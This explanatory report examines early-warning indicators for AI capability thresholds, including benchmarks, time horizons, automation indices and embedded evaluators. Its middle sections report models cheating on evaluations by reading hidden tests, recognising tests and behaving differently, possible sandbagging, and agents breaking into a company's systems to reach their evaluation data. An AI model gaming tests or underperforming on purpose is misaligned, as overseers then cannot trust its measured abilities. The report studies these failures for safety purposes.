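Claims about whole research projects are more striking but harder to check. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that, according to Anthropic's protein designers, Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design tenfold. It also reports that the model produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets without human help. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred its molecular biology hypotheses to those of earlier Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. These are the company's own results, and the drug candidates still need study. That preference is also compatible with the reviewers' complaint that Mythos 5 rarely had a new idea, since its hypotheses could be better than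 a weaker model's and still be ones that a good scientist would already have had.

Anthropic made a similar claim in November, saying that Mythos 5.2 had accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Such predictions are useful for vaccines and gene therapy as well as for causing harm. But predicting a structure is one step in a project, and the graders in that month's exercises still gave the model's users very low marks for feasibility.

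Measuring gains in ordinary research could therefore give a false alarm. It could also miss a danger, because legitimate work rarely includes the later stages of a weapons project. A model's separate skills don't always match its overall ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology, yet Anthropic gave Opus 5 looser biology filters because it over-complicated its work and misjudged the scope of tasks. He asks why Fable needs the stricter filters if Opus 5 does not.

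Even a good proxy would give notice only if the developer had decided beforehand what result would count. Anthropic can run a computational test quickly, but it discounts high scores because real work is harder. Confirmed laboratory results are harder to dismiss, but they take much longer and may come after the model's release. A developer could commit in advance to a combined standard, such as an average score above the best of the 57 people and laboratory success on most of a fixed set of harmless targets. Anthropic calls its current marks "benchmarks of notable capability" and ties no particular decision to them.

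Outside scientists could supply some of the missing evidence, but the safeguards limit what they can test. Fable's filters restrict advanced biology, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs biomedical researchers who want the less restricted model to a verification programme. Independent measurements of the strongest Claude models' abilities in biology will therefore come mostly from organisations that Anthropic has approved.

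## Can a warning fail because the model recognises or games the test?

Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 is sound only if the model performed as well as it could in the exercises it was based on. Any conclusion that a model is below a threshold depends on the same assumption. A score can also be too high if the model finds a way to pass without doing the task.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Effect on the warning |
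|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation: testers fail to draw out the model's best work | Too low | Late or missing |
| Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging" | Too low | Late or missing |
| The model recognises a test and behaves differently | Either way, depending on what it takes the test to measure | Late, early or unreadable |
| Cheating: the model scores by a forbidden shortcut | Too high if testers count it as success, possibly too low if they count it as failure | False alarm, or late |

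A score that is too low is the dangerous error, because the developer carries on without the safeguards it needs. Weak elicitation is the best documented cause, and it probably hid progress from Irregular in November 2025. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic also had so much trouble drawing out that model's ability on one sabotage test that it lost confidence in the result, and it had no other test.

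### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating did the most damage to METR's June 2026 attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

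| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None stated; far outside the reliable range |

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if testers count cheating as failure, 50 per cent if they discard those runs and 80 per cent if they count cheating as success. METR's horizon uses a 50 per cent success rate, so the task would be beyond the model's horizon under the first method, exactly on it under the second and well within it under the third.

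The standard method counts runs in which the model cheats as failures. This is correct if the model cheats only when it cannot solve the task, but it hides real ability if the model cheats because the shortcut is quicker. Discarding the runs instead left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of METR's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

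If a developer had set its warning line at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would have been below it by the first reading and above it by the other two. The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that is about 18 months of progress. This is twice the time between February, when Anthropic admitted that its autonomy tests had saturated, and its declaration in November.

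Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest of three readings puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of them robust. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

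That verdict was reasonable for a threshold as distant as a superhuman research agent, but it is a poor basis for early warning, because developers run early-warning tests partly to find out whether a model has departed from the trend. OpenAI had also supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

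Sol may not have been the first model with this problem. GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours by METR's standard rules and 13 hours with its exploits counted, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a partly AI-written news report. If those figures are right, the ratio between the two methods' results grew from about 2 to 24 within a few models.

### What the model thinks the test is for

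Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions the possibility in its written reasoning. This count misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it, and includes cases where a model wrongly suspects one.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI, compares six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checks whether a model obeys a warning it comes across during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real sessions, where the suspicion was false.

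All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. The reason seems to be what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they worked out that it was about obeying warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

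An experiment supports this explanation. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the right purpose and telling it the wrong one moved that rate substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only roughly and tested only six models. They also measured behaviour, so their result does not show that models hide abilities. But a similar mistake about purpose could distort a test of dangerous ability. A model that mistook a virology test for a test of caution might give vague answers, and its developer might read them as ignorance.

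Anthropic's newest models may react more strongly than earlier ones to being told about a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

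This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning a test changes little, but peralice's added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, which is closer to their experiment on stating a test's purpose. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and has since become less sure of the post's original, more alarming interpretation.

Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate coding task with exploitable flaws, so a low rate on tests designed to catch cheating doesn't show that a model's scores on ordinary ability tests are free of it. METR anticipated this problem in its June post on Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and warned that it could become more worried if future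 models showed much less.

OpenAI expects the problem to grow. Infobae reports that in early December 2026 the company acknowledged that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that look deliberately placed. An environment that seems real to one generation can look artificial to the next, even if testers built it from real conversations. OpenAI warned that developers could then overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

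Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

Testers mainly respond by making their tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has begun to base scenarios on transcripts of its own staff's work and to run them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI also monitors its models in training and real use, and runs AI auditors with large computing budgets to search for failures. Monitoring real use largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but developers cannot wait to see whether customers build weapons with a model, so they still need tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests will have to become more realistic with every generation of models.

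### Checking for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would be the worst case for an early warning because it could lower the scores that trigger safeguards. Anthropic thinks a model could sandbag on a person's instructions or of its own accord. Its reason might be harmless, such as a reluctance to behave dishonestly that would lower its score on a test of deception. It might also underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

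Anthropic checks for this by having one model read another's test transcripts. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate mistakes. The final model produced 403 of the transcripts on non-biological tasks, and a version trained not to refuse produced the other 597 on biological tasks.

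The sample is large enough to detect frequent underperformance. If the grader could recognise every case and found none in the 403 transcripts, the model could still be underperforming in up to about 0.7 per cent of such runs (3/403, the usual approximation for 95 per cent confidence), which would be too rare to change most scores. But a grader that reads only text will miss a model that gives a plausible wrong answer without revealing why. According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledged in November that AI judges may overlook harmful material and may favour models from their own developer. Here, the grader and the tested model were both Anthropic's.

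For Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that a model was unlikely to underperform on purpose without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Current evidence gives this argument some support. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that 13 models from 2025 could change their written reasoning as instructed in only 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of attempts. Thezvi accepts that the argument may work for now but expects it to fail once models are capable enough for the failure to matter.

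### Anthropic's case in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this problem as part of a larger, eight-claim argument about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The argument mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its first claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do much without their overseers noticing. If so, it would also be hard for them to underperform convincingly across many tests.

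A model's covert ability must be tested, and a model that was holding back would do badly on the test. Thezvi made this point about Opus 4.6 in February. On a test that gives the model a harmful side task alongside its main one, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessors in two of three conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower scores were real, and the model's good results in other settings made sandbagging improbable. Thezvi remained suspicious because a model with something to hide would have reason to fail the test.

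Besides the first claim, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage. It bases the claim about misalignment on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question and its direct assessment of their alignment. These four arguments are stronger than one if they can fail separately, but evaluation awareness would weaken both the direct assessment and, to the extent that it came from similar tests, the experience with earlier models.

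The report acknowledges several of these weaknesses. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment might appear only in situations that testers rarely create. Anthropic thinks more realistic tests are not enough, so it intends to keep parallel lines of argument.

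METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

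Reviewers working from a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they cannot rerun a test with better elicitation or search the transcripts for signs that the model recognised the test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced five days earlier that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, but the October reviewers had started under the older terms.

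### Does the problem grow with the tier?

Test recognition and gaming probably do undermine the tests that developers use to show that a model is below a threshold. Models close to a higher tier are stronger, and OpenAI finds that stronger models detect tests more easily. The tests also become more elaborate. A multiple-choice question gives a model little to examine, while a simulated week of research needs files, tools and colleagues, any of which may contain an inconsistency or a shortcut. Long tasks are scarce, so a few spoiled runs can leave the top of the scale unmeasured, as happened with Sol.

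Demonstrations of a capability are much less vulnerable to a model recognising or gaming the test. OpenAI's experts checked that Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system worked, and if the model was holding back, those results underestimate its ability. Even cheating can reveal cyber capability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to reach information about their own evaluation. The break-in ruined the evaluation but showed that they could get into a real company's systems.

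For automated AI research, inflated scores are the more likely problem. If newer models cheat more on benchmarks and graders miss it, a developer will overestimate how fast its models are improving. Records of the work models do for staff are a useful check because they don't depend on how a benchmark is scored.

Biology tests are the most vulnerable to gaming because their verdicts depend on evidence of what models cannot do. A main reason for June's verdict was that Mythos 5 produced few new ideas, but a model that withheld its best ideas would look much the same, and graders without an answer key could not tell the difference. However, Mythos 5 also gave its users a lot of help in the same trials, which would be odd for a model trying to look weak. Testers could check for withholding by comparing a model's work on weapons exercises with its work on ordinary drug design, where it has less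 reason to suspect a test of dangerous abilities.

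## Which new warning indicators have been proposed, and how well do they work?

As older tests have stopped working, researchers and developers have proposed many replacements. Some are harder tests. Others track the trend across many models, measure how much of a company's research AI already does, or rely on outsiders to notice trouble. A good indicator would move long before a model reached the threshold and would not max out before that point. Outsiders could check it, and neither a developer nor a model could easily distort it. No indicator tried so far has all of these qualities.

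### Harder tests

One approach is to make the test resemble a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a threat simulation. People act out a large part of an attack in harmless form, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often they succeed. The developer then doesn't have to guess which single obstacle holds attackers back. The wet-lab trial with novices was a test of this kind, and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks do something similar with the model working alone. Both had timing problems. The trial took almost eight months to produce results, and the hardest network was too easy for the best models the first time the institute used it.

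Written benchmarks are faster to run but soon become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field, found that models saturate tests within months, even those expected to stay difficult for years. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to defeat memorisation, came out in March 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 per cent on it by February 2026. They recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, programs that generate fresh questions for each run, and secret question sets under strict access controls.

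These remedies mainly stop models from remembering answers. They don't make questions harder for a model that has mastered the skill. Secrecy also depends on who has the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score.

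Unsolved research problems can serve as warning tests because a model can't have memorized the answers. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The test also has little room left to measure improvement, because the next model can add only three percentage points.

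*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of AI's role in its research, describes the experiment and also a test of judgement, a skill that models still lack. Models are weakest at choosing what to work on, so this test could stay informative for longer. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made the better choice in 51 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance alone can move each figure by eight or nine points either way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Because Anthropic chose moments when the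 person had erred, a score above 50 per cent doesn't mean that the models have better judgement than its researchers.

Uplift trials give stronger evidence, and developers could speed them up by doing part of the work in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes comparing three groups on AI research tasks: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Once a developer has results for people alone, it can add a new model's unaided score with little extra work. Testing people with AI still requires new participants for each model, and their skills vary, so results from different years are hard to compare.

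A developer can get an even earlier signal while a model is still in training. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring the model's perplexity on scientific and technical writing, since a model that understands a subject predicts texts about it better. A sudden improvement on virology papers, for example, could prompt the developer to prepare its slower tests before training ends. But perplexity would not show what the model could do with that knowledge.

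### Forecasts instead of pass marks

A pass mark applies to one model, whereas a trend across models can be used to predict when a capability will arrive, and that prediction can later be checked. Anthropic has published such a forecast based on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that the horizon now doubles about every four months, down from seven. If this continues, models could complete tasks of several days during 2026 and several weeks in 2027.

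The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every four months would reach 40 hours (a working week) in September 2026 and 160 hours (a working month) in May 2027. Doubling every seven months would reach them in February 2027 and April 2028. In cyber, the UK institute's trend has already proved too slow. METR's results also become unreliable above 16 hours, so its current tasks cannot confirm whether models reach 40 hours on schedule. None of the higher thresholds is defined by a time horizon, so even an accurate forecast would not show when a model will reach one.

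An index that combines many benchmarks, like the one METR used to estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, depends less on any single test. But a change in pace becomes clear only after months of new models.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers revenue, which he considers the hardest measure to game because customers pay only for AI that is useful to them. He finds that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration may come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue has grown tenfold a year while OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold.

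An invented example shows how large this effect can be. One company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Revenue also gives no information about unreleased models, and a warning is most useful before release.

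Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment to be robust signals, and specific predicted dates to be weak ones. Forecasters cannot build a track record on a single event that has not happened, such as the arrival of human-level AI. The RAND team therefore recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that users can identify accurate forecasters and give their predictions more weight. This would suit the higher thresholds, which developers may reach within that period. But forecasters who do well on precise questions may do badly on vague ones, and the thresholds are often vague.

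### Fourteen measures of automated research

The most relevant evidence on automated AI research is inside AI companies. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, proposed 14 measures covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still supervise the work. They also rated how feasible each measure is and how sensitive the information would be.

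| Measure | What the company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of research skill | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas to test | High | Low | Tests saturate and are tidier than real research |
| 2. Controlled comparisons | Results for people alone, AI alone, and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate | Participants differ, so results are hard to compare over time |
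| 3. Sabotage drills | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Drills don't show whether models would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | High | Low to moderate | Models recognise tests |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | The figure doesn't reveal the cause of the gain |
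| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | High | Low | People judge their own speed-up badly |
| 7. AI in major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time spent is a poor guide to output |
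| 9. Defects in AI's work | Share of AI-written code and analyses with faults, and when staff found them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Checks may miss AI's errors more often than human ones |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Models' real attempts to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | The count leaves out whatever models hide successfully |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Headcount may hold up or rise until AI can do the last human tasks |
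| 12. Use of computing power | Split among training, experiments, internal use of models and customers | Moderate to high | High | Market demand and efficiency gains also change the split |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs also raise it |
| 14. Permission lists | What models may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |

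Capital share shows how a single measure can mislead. A company that spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on staff and other costs has a capital share of 75 per cent. If AI lets it halve its staff and other costs, the share rises to 86 per cent. The share rises by the same amount if the company automates nothing and doubles its computing budget for a larger training run. Data on how the company uses its computing power would help distinguish the two cases, since automation should increase the amount used by models working inside the company. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together.

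The main limitation for early warning is that many of the measures record automation only after it has happened. Scores on tests of research skill change earlier, but nobody can reliably use them to predict when automation will happen. Lists of what models are permitted to do may also give some notice, because a company has to decide to let models launch large training runs before they do so routinely.

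The measures could also change very little just as research speeds up most. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50 per cent, 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent adds only nine points to the measured share but makes research ten times as fast. Real research would speed up much less, because experiments need computing power. But Chan and colleagues conclude without the formula that if AI took over the last task that depended on people, such as setting the direction of research, progress could accelerate dramatically while the metrics barely moved.

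Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues worry that some might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company courting investors could have a motive to overstate it. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run the surveys using a standard method, and that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Sarma and colleagues also see a collective action problem, since a company that publishes its figures when others don't may help its competitors and attract regulators' attention.

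### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, its own measure of research automation, on 17 September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

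Anthropic placed its research on this scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and worked at AL3 or above on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A fair comparison over time also needs the same rater throughout, because a newer model might rate more generously than an older one. According to Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes that any leading developer could reproduce the index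 with third-party validation.

The index rose steeply before Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, and it became public 54 days before the declaration. But two readings are too few for a forecast. If the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising by about 25 points every six months, it will reach half in February 2027, but if it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would pass half by early October 2026.

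The index may also focus on the wrong level of automation. Under the simple formula above, a 26 per cent share would make research only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, which is closer to AL3 than to AL4. If so, a company could double its pace while AI still led only a modest share of the work.

Anthropic released two other measurements at the same time. One covered the agents working inside the company, about 30,000 at any moment on its most-used platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of them. A rise in blocked actions could be a warning, but it could also mean Anthropic had made the monitor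 stricter.

The other measurement was the share of computing power that went to safety work. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 per cent of all computing power for AI research and 12 per cent of the part that AI systems used for research. Outsiders have not confirmed these figures. The website Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions.

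### Staff opinions and research inputs

Surveys are cheap and quick, but their record is poor. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

The main question in Anthropic's February survey of 16 staff was also badly designed, as METR explained in May 2026. It asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five respondents at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. METR had no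 reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them, but warned that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation. It recommended neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1 per cent".

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview came from a larger sample, a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also found that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but thought this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. METR later estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. These figures measure different things, so a company could choose whichever one suited its argument unless it had committed to one beforehand.

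METR also asked in May for indicators that change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research. Efficiency can provide early warning because researchers usually find a better training method before they use it for a full-sized model. They can train small models with the old and new methods and compare how much computing power each method needs to reach the same score. If the new method needs half as much, efficiency has doubled.

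However, tests on small models can understate the improvement. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Efficiency figures also don't show whether people or AI found the better method. METR saw data on Anthropic's training efficiency in the autumn, which was part of what it had asked for, but outsiders cannot track these figures over time.

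### Signals from outside

Incidents can reveal abilities that tests miss, and unlike tests, they have no maximum score. METR published its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face on 26 August 2026, after OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. An incident report therefore tends to come too late for the model involved, though it can still help with the next one. Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks for incidents and how much it discloses.

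Data on misuse are slower still. Anthropic's September report on threats covered activity as far back as December 2025.

Independent replication is a check on developers' claims. Sarma and colleagues note that outside testers often record substantially lower scores than developers report, partly because developers use unusual prompts. They also report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. For early warning, the lower score can be the less useful one, because an outside tester may have failed to draw out what the model can do. Most outside testers must also wait until a model is public.

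Embedded evaluators avoid that delay. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own staff. METR did an early version of this, spending 11 weeks inside the company and publishing its findings five days before Anthropic declared the research threshold met. No other outside signal on AI research came as close to the company's own evidence.

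The arrangement still depends on the company's cooperation. METR relies on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for access to models and free use of them. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review and the one in October, and METR wants companies to be able to redact future reviews but not veto them. Redactions can also leave readers little to check, as they did in November.

### How the indicators compare

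| Indicator | How early does it move? | Can it saturate? | Can outsiders check it? | How easy is it to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat simulations and uplift trials | Late, because results can take months | Yes, as the UK networks did | Yes, if an outside body runs them | Hard for a developer, but a model could hold back |
| Harder or refreshed benchmarks | Early, until models master them | Yes, often within months | Yes, if outsiders hold the questions | Fairly easy, by training on similar tasks |
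| Extrapolated time horizons | Early, if the trend holds | Not in principle, but long tasks run out | Mostly, for released models | Moderately easy |
| Capability indices | Months after the pace changes | Slowly, if someone keeps adding harder tests | Only for released models | Moderately easy |
| Revenue | After release | No | Partly, from published accounts | Hard |
| Training efficiency and research spending | Before the next model exists | No | Not without the company's data | Easy, by choosing a favourable method |
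| R&D Automation Index | Before Anthropic's declaration, in the one case so far | Yes, at 100 per cent | Not yet | Easy while the company's own models do the rating |
| Staff surveys | Early, but with large errors | Only if the answers have a top option | Not without the company's data | Easy, through the wording |
| Incident and misuse reports | After the event | No | Partly | Easy, by not looking or not reporting |
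| Embedded evaluators | Early, if they see unreleased models | No | Only by trusting the evaluators | The company can restrict access or publication |

Outsiders cannot see most of the indicators that change earliest, and the public ones, such as revenue and incidents, change late. Embedded evaluators are the most promising way around this, provided they can publish enough for a warning to be useful.

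Combining indicators also helps. Suppose each of three indicators gives a warning 80 per cent of the time when a threshold is near and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. If their errors are independent, a developer that acts when at least two of them give a warning will act about 90 per cent of the time when the threshold is near and about 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The advantage shrinks if the indicators share a source of error, as a survey, an automation index and a code count from the same company could.

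### Should a warning set off a fixed response?

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, saturated benchmarks meant to last, and gained users very quickly, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute what it means when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to organise a continuing assessment and give people a common vocabulary.

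Developers' experience supports much of this. Anthropic had to reword its AI research threshold repeatedly. A fixed threshold can also give a tiny difference too much importance. In August 2026, Anthropic's private estimate put the company just below the threshold, but the estimate was far too uncertain to show which side it was on.

The counterargument is that a warning without a preset trigger obliges nobody to act. Nobody had promised to do anything when an AI system passed a bar examination, so the lack of a response is weak evidence against triggers. Developers who had made commitments in advance usually took some action. Anthropic and OpenAI switched on safeguards before they had proof that their models needed them, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. By contrast, the UK institute's cyber trend had no threshold or commitment attached,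 and OpenAI showed no public sign of using it to plan its safeguards.

Sarma and colleagues still want decision-makers to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, and they suggest two: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research.

On Anthropic's index, the result for the second trigger depends heavily on what "substantially automated" means. If it means that Claude leads the work, the August figure was 26 per cent, so on the published data the trigger would not have gone off before Anthropic declared its own threshold met. If it means that Claude does large parts of the work under close direction, the figure was already above 90 per cent.

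The two positions are compatible if the automatic response is modest. Crossing a threshold could require a developer to repeat its slower trials, show the data to outside evaluators and publish a reasoned decision by a fixed date. A false alarm would then cause little disruption, so the threshold could be set low enough to give notice. Halting development is much more disruptive, and a single number is a poor basis for that decision. Anthropic could use its index this way by naming the share at which outsiders would re-rate the work and the company would reopen its assessment. It presented the index in September as information for the public, governments and researchers, and the press accounts of the launch mention no level at which it would act.

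## How much notice would safeguards at the higher tiers need?

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to finish the safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. A model can pass the warning line the day after a test, so the developer may not find out until the next one. Testers then need time to analyse the result, and engineers need time to build the safeguards. The safety buffer has to cover the capability that models gain during these delays, plus an allowance for measurement error.

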